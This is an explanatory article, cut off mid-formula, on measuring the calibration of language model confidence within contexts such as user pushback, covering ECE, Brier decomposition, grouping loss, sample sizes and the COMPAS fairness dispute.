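# Context-conditional calibration: why one calibration score can mislead

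## Confidence, calibration and what an average can hide

A forecaster is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it rains on about 70% of the days for which a weather service gave a 70% chance of rain, the service is calibrated at that level. A large language model can be judged the same way if each of its answers comes with a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that can be read as the probability that the answer is correct. Language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, so a user who can't tell them apart can use the confidence to decide which answers to check.

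Researchers usually compute calibration over a whole test set and report a single figure. Context-conditional calibration is stricter because it requires confidence to match accuracy within each named context. Context means whatever surrounds the question in a conversation, including earlier turns, the user's attitude, the stakes and the wording. A model can get a perfect score on the usual measure and still fail the stricter requirement in every context.

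### Expected calibration error

The most common definition of calibration comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Calibration is a condition on groups of answers. Ten answers with confidence 0.7 should include seven correct ones, but the ten did not necessarily each have a 70% chance of being correct. Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi (2023) make this point in *Fair Spatial Indexing*, a paper on prediction errors across neighbourhoods. Some of the ten may have been near certainties and others close to guesses.

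A test rarely contains many answers with exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in that bin, and $n$ is the number of answers in the whole test. The term $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the mean confidence of all answers in the bin. Bins with more answers get more weight.

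*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example in which a classifier labels nine inputs as cat, dog or toad and gets six right. If the answers are sorted by confidence into five bins of equal width, they fall into three of the bins.

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 |
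| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 |

Weighting the gaps by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 gives an ECE of about 0.104. Most of it comes from the top bin, which holds two right answers, at 0.83 and 0.85, and a wrong one at 0.92. With ten bins instead of five, the wrong answer is alone in its bin, so the right answers no longer offset it, and the ECE of the same nine answers rises to about 0.18. Two ECE figures are comparable only if they were computed with the same bins.

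Despite this weakness, scientific publications usually report ECE, according to the textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026). Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark of very hard questions, uses a closely related measure as a central metric. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test in which models fill gaps in proofs, and describes that range as respectable.

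The absolute value in the formula removes the direction of the error. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a signed measure, mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. Models tended to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones.

### Brier score and AUROC

A perfect ECE is easy to get. If we replace the confidence on each of Pavlovic's nine answers with 0.667, all nine fall in a single bin where confidence equals accuracy, and the ECE is zero. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) prove more generally, in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, that a constant confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy always has zero calibration error. That constant is the base rate, and it doesn't help a user find the three wrong answers.

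Two other measures reflect what the constant leaves out. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so chance level is 0.5, and perfect separation is 1.

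| Nine answers, six correct | Original confidences | 0.667 on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (five bins) | 0.104 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| AUROC | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The useless version has the better ECE, but its AUROC drops to chance. A standard decomposition in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) explains why its Brier score hardly changes. The score is the sum of two parts: the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, and the variation in outcomes that remains among answers with the same confidence. In this example, the first part is larger for the original confidences, and the second is smaller by almost the same amount. A model can therefore have a better Brier score than another model and still be worse calibrated. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving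 every confidence leaves it unchanged but can make calibration much worse.

A larger simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) leads to the same conclusion. They generated 100,000 artificial questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. A constant confidence of 0.5 scored an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. A second, far more informative estimator used each question's true chance of a correct answer and scored 0.01, 0.17 and 0.83 on the same measures. Its ECE was slightly worse than the constant's, although its Brier score and AUROC were better.

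### Four ways to read a model's confidence

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computes a probability for each possible next token. It has no single measure of confidence, but researchers have several ways to obtain a confidence score from it.

Verbalized confidence is what a model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "61%" or "medium". *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced the method by training GPT-3 to write its confidence after its answers to arithmetic problems.

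Sequence likelihood is calculated from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. A common version takes their geometric mean so that long answers do not score low just because they are long. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of about 0.71.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured P(True) by showing a model a question and the model's own proposed answer, asking whether the answer was true or false, and reading off the probability of "true".

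A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, to predict whether an answer is correct. Researchers need graded answers to train it, and they need access to the activations, which outside users of commercial models do not have.

These readings measure slightly different things. As Lin and colleagues point out, token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about the claim. If an answer has many good paraphrases, each may have a low probability even when the claim is hardly in doubt. Verbalized confidence avoids that problem and works with any model that writes text, but the stated number may not reflect what goes on inside the network. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model for forecasting events had an ECE of 0.093 by its verbalized confidence and 0.044 by a probe. Forecasts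 with a stated confidence of 0.93 came true 70% of the time.

Changing the reading can change the result more than changing the model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, computed all four readings for three small open models. The table gives the ECE of the models' first answers to trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset.

| Model | Sequence likelihood | Verbalized confidence | P(True) | Probe |
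|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.220 | 0.229 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.314 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.102 | 0.264 | 0.257 | 0.083 |

The probe has an advantage because Zhang and colleagues trained it to reduce this error, while the other three columns had no such correction. The order among those three also isn't fixed. On science questions, Gemma's ECE was about 0.15 for each of them. Probes can also miss wrong answers. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe was far better calibrated than the verbalized score on factual questions, but it failed to detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently.

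### A perfect score with an error of 15 points in every context

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, however that confidence is measured. A tester runs it through 1,000 conversations. In 500 neutral conversations, the user simply asks a question, and the model is right 95% of the time. In the other 500, the user disputes the model's first answer (known as pushback), and the model's next answer is right 65% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the difference matches what Zhang and colleagues observed when a persuasive message followed a model's answer.

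The tester counts 475 correct answers in the neutral conversations and 325 after pushback, for a total of 800 out of 1,000. Every answer has confidence 0.80, which matches the pooled accuracy of 80%, so the ECE is zero. But 0.80 is wrong for both kinds of conversation. A user who reads it expects a 20% risk of error, while the actual risk is 5% in neutral conversations and 35% after pushback.

If the tester changes the mix so that only 100 of the 1,000 conversations contain pushback, the model gets 855 neutral answers right and 65 after pushback, for a pooled accuracy of 92%. Confidence is still 0.80, so the ECE is 0.12. In general, if a share $q$ of the conversations contains pushback, pooled accuracy is $0.95 - 0.30q$ and the ECE is $|0.15 - 0.30q|$.

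| Share with pushback | Pooled accuracy | Pooled ECE | Pooled direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0.15 | underconfident |
| 10% | 92% | 0.12 | underconfident |
| 50% | 80% | 0 | none |
| 90% | 68% | 0.12 | overconfident |
| 100% | 65% | 0.15 | overconfident |

The model is the same in every row. Its pooled ECE is a perfect 0 when users push back in half of the conversations, but 0.12 when they push back in a tenth, as high as the figure for GPT-5.2 on the proof test. With pushback in 90% of conversations, the score is also 0.12, but for the opposite fault. A pooled ECE therefore depends on the test mix as well as the model. If a developer tests mostly on neutral questions and then releases the model to argumentative users, the published score is for the wrong mix, and readers can't tell this from the score alone.

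Matta and colleagues argue that calibration depends on both a confidence function and a distribution of questions, and that a function calibrated on the whole distribution can be badly off on part of it. Their proof uses the examples that the model answers incorrectly, where only a confidence of zero would be calibrated because the examples are selected by outcome. Pushback is a fairer test because it is visible before anyone grades the answer, so a better confidence estimate could take it into account. In the half-and-half mix, replacing 0.80 with 0.95 in neutral conversations and 0.65 after pushback would leave the ECE at zero, but it would lower the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1375 and raise AUROC from 0.50 to 0.73. The 0.0225 difference in Brier score is the square of the 15-point error. It is an example of grouping loss, the error left when answers with the same confidence have different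 true chances of being correct.

### Why the gaps cancel

The example works because ECE averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence within each bin before taking the absolute value. Contexts where accuracy exceeds confidence contribute positive gaps and contexts where it falls short contribute negative ones, so they offset each other in the average.

Write $g_{c,m}$ for the signed gap, accuracy minus confidence, of context $c$ in bin $m$, and $n_{c,m}$ for the number of answers there. If each answer belongs to exactly one context and every context uses the same bins, then

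$$\text{pooled ECE} = \sum_m \left|\sum_c \frac{n_{c,m}}{n}\, g_{c,m}\right| \;\le\; \sum_m \sum_c \frac{n_{c,m}}{n}\,\bigl|g_{c,m}\bigr| \;=\; \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\,\text{ECE}_c$$

where $n_c$ is the number of answers in context $c$ and $\text{ECE}_c$ is the ECE within it. The middle step is the triangle inequality: the size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes. Pooled ECE can thus never exceed the weighted average of the per-context ECEs. The two are equal only when, within each bin, no two contexts err in opposite directions. In the half-and-half mix the left side is $|0.5 \times 0.15 - 0.5 \times 0.15| = 0$ and the right side is 0.15. The right side stays at 0.15 for every mix in the table above.

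Shaham and colleagues prove a version of this inequality for neighbourhoods, using one overall gap per neighbourhood instead of a set of bins. Applying their argument to each bin gives the inequality here. They also prove that dividing the groups further never lowers the average error, but in practice part of the increase can be noise. If each context contains only one answer, even a perfectly calibrated set of answers at 0.80 confidence has an average error of 0.32, because each correct answer is off by 0.2 and each wrong one by 0.8. A per-context ECE is informative only if the context contains enough answers for chance to average out.

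The inequality can fail if the contexts don't share the same bins. Kadavath and colleagues compute ECE with ten bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, so the bin edges depend on the data. If a tester recomputes the edges for each context, the difference between pooled and per-context scores reflects the change of bins as well as the change of context. Using the same edges for every context avoids this.

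A long-standing criticism of ECE is that errors can cancel within a bin. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, warned that overconfident and underconfident predictions in one bin can bring the measured error close to zero. In an example from *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), half the predictions have confidence 0.25, half have 0.75, and every outcome is a fair coin toss. The true error is 0.25, but putting them all in one bin gives a measured error of zero. Narrower bins fix this by separating 0.25 from 0.75, but they don't help in the pushback example, where every answer has a confidence of exactly 0.80 and only the surrounding conversation distinguishes the good answers from the doubtful ones.

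### Cancellation in real models

Detommaso and colleagues give the plausible case of a score that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states, yet perfectly calibrated over both together. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) reports measurements from a system that predicts early on whether an AI agent will succeed at its task. After a correction for base rates, the pooled calibration gaps were 0.017 for predictions of success and 0.042 for predictions of failure, while three subsets of the data had gaps of 0.142, 0.111 and 0.105.

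*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, covering twelve language models on four datasets. For each pairing of model and dataset, the researchers trained a system to place inputs with similar calibration errors near each other. They then used this system, rather than groups chosen in advance, to divide fresh test examples into regions of likely overconfidence and underconfidence. In 18 of the 48 pairings, calibration error in the worse region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and in those 18 the worse region held 41% of the test examples on average. In the other pairings the difference was smaller, and some models were overconfident in much the same way on all inputs, which a pooled score captures well enough. All twelve were base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant.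 The regions came from the content of the inputs, with no user objecting, flattering or raising the stakes.

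## Measures of calibration within contexts

Grouping loss was 0.0225 in the half-and-half mix of neutral and pushback conversations. The theory of scoring rules shows how grouping loss relates to the other parts of the Brier score, and why confidences and outcomes alone are not enough to determine it.

### Three parts of the Brier score

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected loss is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. Suppose an answer has a true chance $q$ of being correct and the model gives it confidence $s$. The expected squared error is

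$$q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2 = (s-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $s$, so the best possible confidence is $s = q$. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, proved that the average loss under any proper scoring rule is the sum of three parts. For the Brier score they are

$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

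Here $S$ is the confidence and $Y$ is the outcome. $C$ is the share of correct answers among all answers with the same confidence. $Q$ is the true chance that a particular answer is correct, given everything about the input, including the conversation around it. Calibration loss is the same term as in the two-part split of the Brier score. The remaining variation in outcomes splits into grouping loss and irreducible loss. Grouping loss measures how far the true chances of individual answers lie from $C$, and irreducible loss is what would remain if every confidence equalled $Q$.

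In the half-and-half mix, $S$ and $C$ are both 0.80, so calibration loss is zero. $Q$ is 0.95 in neutral conversations and 0.65 after pushback, both 0.15 from $C$, so grouping loss is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. Irreducible loss is the average of $0.95 \times 0.05$ and $0.65 \times 0.35$, or 0.1375. The total is $0 + 0.0225 + 0.1375 = 0.16$. Other mixes divide the loss differently among the three terms.

| Share with pushback | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
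|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0700 |
| 10% | 0.0144 | 0.0081 | 0.0655 | 0.0880 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 | 0.1600 |
| 90% | 0.0144 | 0.0081 | 0.2095 | 0.2320 |
| 100% | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2500 |

Calibration loss and grouping loss add up to 0.0225 in every row, so the mix affects only how much of the error in the model's confidence shows up as miscalibration.

These figures assume that all answers within a context have the same chance of being correct. Suppose instead that half the questions after pushback are easy and half are hard, and that the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right, which still averages to 65%. The Brier score is still 0.16, but grouping loss rises to about 0.054 and irreducible loss falls to about 0.106. Knowing the context would remove 0.0225 of the grouping loss.

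A correction that uses only the confidence can't remove any grouping loss. Kull and Flach give an example with eight items and two models. The first model gives four items a score of 0.9 and the other four a score of 0.3, and the second model differs only in using 0.4 instead of 0.3. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.235 on the scale used here (Kull and Flach add up both classes, which doubles every figure). The whole improvement is in calibration loss. Grouping loss is 0.031 for both models because they group the items the same way. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026), which generalizes the same decomposition, gives a starker example in which a score is perfectly calibrated although the true chances behind it are 0.9 or 0.1. If the two are equally common and every item gets 0.5, grouping loss is 0.16, more than the irreducible loss of 0.09.

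### Grouping loss in trained models

Nobody can observe $Q$ directly, so researchers estimate a lower bound on grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) uses a decision tree to divide the answers in one confidence bin into regions, then compares accuracy across the regions. If a bin with confidence 0.7 splits into equal halves with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, grouping loss in that bin is at least 0.01. Chance differences between regions would inflate the estimate, so the method draws the regions with one set of data, measures accuracy with another, and subtracts the variation expected from noise. It also subtracts the variation that comes from putting different confidences into one bin.

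Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers on a dataset of paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renditions of familiar objects. Most had substantial grouping loss. One classifier, ConvNeXt, was calibrated overall after a standard correction but was still strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others. The researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs. A text classifier showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on five topics absent from its training and no evidence of it on five familiar ones. Testing only on familiar inputs can therefore miss grouping loss.

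Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, extended the measurement to language models. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth years of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how consistent its repeated answers were. The calibration curve for everyone together was close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. When they split the results by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

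In their totals, calibration loss was at least four times the estimated grouping loss for every combination of two models, two ways of obtaining confidence and three kinds of question. Most of the avoidable error was therefore miscalibration that a pooled score can detect. But the grouping loss estimates are lower bounds, and an average can hide large differences in small groups. If 2% of the answers are 40 percentage points less accurate than the rest at the same confidence, grouping loss rises by only about 0.003.

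### Scores that separate the contexts

A tester who knows which context each answer came from can use several simpler measures. Suppose 10% of conversations contain pushback, and a developer raises confidence to 0.95 in neutral conversations but leaves it at 0.80 after pushback. Neutral answers are now calibrated, but answers after pushback are as overconfident as before.

| Measure | Question it answers | Value in the example |
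|---|---|---|
| Pooled ECE | How large is the error after contexts offset each other? | 0.015 |
| ECE per context | How large is the error in this kind of conversation? | 0 neutral, 0.15 pushback |
| Average over contexts, weighted by answers | What error does a typical answer in this mix have? | 0.015 |
| Average over contexts, equal weights | What error does a typical context have? | 0.075 |
| Worst-context ECE | How bad can it get for a user in one of these contexts? | 0.15 |
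| Signed error per context | Is the model overconfident or underconfident here? | 0 neutral, +0.15 pushback |

The correction reduces pooled ECE from 0.12 to 0.015 but doesn't help anyone who disputes an answer. Only the measures that keep pushback separate or give it equal weight show this. ECE@T and InfoECE, two measures for multi-turn conversations, apply calibration error in a similar way.

Signed error, which is positive for overconfidence, is useful because errors in the two directions have different consequences. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider a treatment whose benefit to a sick patient is 19 times its harm to a healthy one, so treatment is worthwhile above a 5% risk. If a predictor gives a patient a risk of 4% and the true risk is higher, the patient loses a large benefit. If the true risk is lower and a cautious doctor treats anyway,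 the harm is small. ECE counts both errors equally. But signed error can be zero in a context with overconfidence at high confidence levels and underconfidence at low ones, so a tester should report it next to the context's ECE.

The theoretical literature often uses a single worst-case definition. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, work with the largest value, over all chosen groups $c$ and tests $w$ of the confidence, of

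$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,c(X)\,w(S)\,(Y-S)\,]\,\bigr|$$

where $c(X)$ is 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for others, and $w(S)$ can pick out a confidence bin. Bounding this value for a whole collection of groups is multicalibration. The expectation runs over all inputs, not only those in the group, so a group's error shrinks in proportion to its size. After the developer's correction, the 15-point error after pushback counts as $0.1 \times 0.15 = 0.015$, and a tolerance of 0.02 would let it pass. A tester who wants equal protection for rare contexts has to divide by each context's share.

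### How many answers a context needs

Dividing a test into contexts and bins leaves fewer answers in each cell, and small cells look miscalibrated by chance. If each answer has confidence 0.80 and an 80% chance of being correct, a cell of 1,000 answers has an average gap of about 0.01 between confidence and accuracy. With 20 answers, the average gap is about 0.07. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these random gaps don't cancel across bins.

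*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions and 15 bins each time. Binned ECE was systematically large, even though the true calibration error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so it can inflate the measured error of a good model more than that of a bad one. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves for a closely related measure that the bias becomes negligible only when there are few bins relative to the number of answers.

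ECE tends to be higher when it is computed from fewer answers. This can distort comparisons between contexts, because a rare context usually has fewer answers. If a test has 950 neutral answers and 50 after pushback, the pushback ECE will tend to be higher even if the model is equally well calibrated in both contexts. A tester can check for this by repeatedly drawing 50 neutral answers and computing the ECE of each draw.

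Better estimators also help. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of answers than with bins of equal width. They recommend either subtracting an estimate of the bias or using as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. They used different estimators to choose among three calibration corrections for each of ten image classifiers. Using ordinary ECE, they chose the best correction for three classifiers, compared with seven using the rising-accuracy method. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the rising-accuracy method for language models. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids bins by fitting a correction to the confidences. To estimate the average absolute error, the correction only has to move each answer's confidence in the right direction. On fresh data, moves in the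 wrong direction lower the estimate instead of raising it.

Picking the worst context adds another upward bias. With 20 perfectly calibrated contexts of 100 answers each, all at confidence 0.80, the median gap is about 0.027 for a single context chosen in advance and about 0.085 for the largest of the 20. Futami and Ishida show that the uncertainty of such a maximum grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of groups and bins. But their result is for errors scaled by group size, so it offers little assurance about the unscaled error of a rare context.

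A rough calculation gives the numbers needed. Suppose a tester wants to detect that answers with confidence 0.80 in one context are really correct 70% of the time. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the number of answers in that cell is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} + 0.84\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 137$$

Five contexts with ten bins each make 50 cells, which require about 6,850 answers in total if the answers spread evenly. Keeping the risk of any false alarm across all 50 cells at 5% raises the requirement to about 290 answers per cell, or 14,500 in total. Detecting a gap of five points instead of ten takes roughly four times as many answers. A tester who can't collect that many can drop the bins and test only the signed error of each context, which takes roughly as many answers per context as one cell does.

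In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) derives a more general limit for ECE. If the calibration gap changes gradually with confidence, the smallest detectable calibration error is about $(\varepsilon/n)^{1/3}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong answers and $n$ is the number of test questions. At an error rate of 15%, this is 0.022 for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, and 0.084 for an MMLU subject with 250 questions. The formula leaves out constant factors, so these values are only orders of magnitude. Because of the cube root, halving the smallest detectable calibration error takes eight times as many questions.

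Wang also shows that measuring calibration for a group that makes up 5% of the data requires 20 times as many labelled answers as measuring it for the whole population with the same precision. This is a serious obstacle for groups such as patients with a rare disease. Conversational contexts are easier to test, because a tester can add a scripted objection to as many questions as needed. Asking the same questions with and without the objection also keeps differences in question difficulty from distorting the comparison.

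### Why someone has to choose the contexts

In principle, contexts could become finer until each contains one input. Grouping loss would then disappear, and calibration would require the confidence for each input to equal that input's own $Q$, a condition no finite test can verify.

Consider two models that give every answer a confidence of 0.80. The first has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. The second is certain to answer 80% of questions correctly and certain to fail on the rest. Grouping loss is zero for the first model and 0.16 for the second, but if a tester draws questions at random and asks each one once, the outcomes have the same distribution for both models, with about 80% correct. The tester can tell the models apart only by using a visible feature that separates the second model's failures from its successes, and has to think of that feature or search for it.

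Repeated sampling partly solves this problem, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A hundred attempts at one question give a good estimate of the model's chance of answering it correctly, but the tester can apply that estimate to a new question only by assuming that the two are alike. Perez-Lebel and colleagues cite general proofs that guarantees for individual inputs are impossible without further assumptions, and they describe calibration within subgroups as the achievable middle ground.

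The choice of groups depends on how people will use the confidence. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, discuss a warning system in Wisconsin schools that predicts each student's chance of graduating on time. Graduation rates did not match the predicted probabilities, either at individual values or on average within the system's three risk categories. But students in the high-risk category graduated less often than the others. That may be enough to decide whom to help first, but not to estimate how many will drop out. Derr and colleagues conclude that no single definition of calibration seems to be the right one. For a chatbot, pushback is a sensible context to name because it is common and easy to recognise.

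### Searching for regions that nobody named

A chosen list of contexts can miss the one that matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found hidden regions in twelve language models with a method that needs no such list, but does need graded answers and access to the model's activations.

1. For each input, record the model's confidence, whether it was right, and its final-layer activations at the last token of the prompt.
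2. Compute the residual, which is the outcome minus the confidence. A correct answer at 0.80 has a residual of +0.20 and a wrong one −0.80.
3. Train a small neural network to turn the activations into positions in a new space. For each input, average the residuals of its neighbours there, with closer neighbours counting more. A negative average indicates overconfidence, and a positive one underconfidence.
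4. Reward the network for making the squares of these averages large. Mixing overconfident and underconfident inputs brings an average close to zero, so the network learns to separate them. A penalty for sparse neighbourhoods discourages it from isolating single inputs and fitting noise.
5. Place unseen test inputs in the space and estimate their error from training neighbours only. Inputs with an estimate below −0.05 form the overconfident region, and those above 0.05 the underconfident one. Then measure calibration error in each region with the test outcomes.

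In artificial data with three clusters of known miscalibration, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. Among the language models, one of the largest differences came from Qwen3-8B when predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Its calibration error in the worse region exceeded its overall error by 0.132 (95% interval 0.116 to 0.148). The excess was 0.124 for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, but only about 0.002 for several other combinations of model and task. On a harder version of MMLU, the regions found for Qwen3-8B cut across school subjects, so a tester grouping the questions by subject would have missed much of the difference.

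The search picks its regions after seeing data, which creates the same problem as picking the worst of many contexts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore shuffled the training and validation outcomes and repeated the whole procedure 20 times for six combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the excess error in the worse region for four of these combinations.

| Model and task | Real outcomes | Shuffled outcomes |
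|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B, preferences | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B, preferences | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, medical exam | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real excess was larger than the shuffled excess in all six cases, and repeated runs with different random starting points found similar regions, so the regions are not just noise. But shuffled outcomes produced an excess of 0.063 for Qwen3-8B, slightly above the 0.06 threshold used to count 18 combinations with pronounced hidden regions. This makes that count less reliable than the six cases with a shuffled comparison. The method also required datasets of about 12,000 to 193,000 examples, and it does not explain why a region is miscalibrated. Its best use may be to suggest contexts that a tester can define in words and check on new data.

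### The case for a single score

Some researchers may reasonably prefer a single Brier score to these measures. Anyone can compute it from confidences and outcomes, without bins or a list of contexts. It is also hard to game, because a model gets the best expected score by giving its true chance of being correct. In the example, ignoring pushback already worsens a model's score by 0.0225. Perez-Lebel and colleagues, who argue for measuring grouping loss, agree that proper scores such as this are valuable for comparing models and choosing among them. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) notes a practical advantage of splitting such scores into calibration and sharpness, which reflects how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. The split requires only the accuracy at each confidence level, while grouping loss depends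 on the unknown $Q$.

Subgroup scores are easy to report selectively. If a critic tests 20 perfectly calibrated contexts separately at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer can hide miscalibration by merging two contexts whose errors offset each other, or by leaving out a context with a bad result.

These are good reasons to rank models by a proper score on the same questions and the same mix of contexts, but weaker reasons to report only that score. A Brier score of 0.16 may come from hard questions or from poor confidence estimates. Rare failures also barely change an average. If 1% of conversations contain pushback and confidence there is 30 points too high, the error adds only 0.0009 to the score, less than many chance differences between models. Testers can manage the risk of selective reporting by naming a few contexts before they see the results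 and publishing the signed error, the number of answers and an interval for each.

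## Calibration within subgroups in fairness research

Calibration within named groups, a requirement that predates language models, means that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that it is a widely accepted standard of fairness in educational and psychological testing. Machine learning researchers took it up during a dispute over software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, and proved that it conflicts with other definitions of fairness. The same conflict arises when the groups are neutral conversations and conversations with pushback.

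### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial risk assessment tool from Northpointe. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts medium and high scores together as higher risk.

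| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Higher-risk rating among people with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Low-risk rating among people with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest among people with a higher-risk rating (predictive value) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

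ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, because those with no new arrest were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated higher-risk. Northpointe replied that the rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups, since about 60% of the people in each group who received it had a new arrest. Chouldechova's analysis of the same data supports both observations. COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race, but its error rates differ by race across the range of possible cutoffs.

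*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a processing error in the data that raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

### What cannot hold together when base rates differ

Chouldechova shows that equal predictive values rule out equal error rates whenever base rates differ. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. The tool correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If a share PPV of all flagged people have a new arrest, there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false flags for each correct one. Dividing the number of false flags by the $(1-p)N$ people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

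$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

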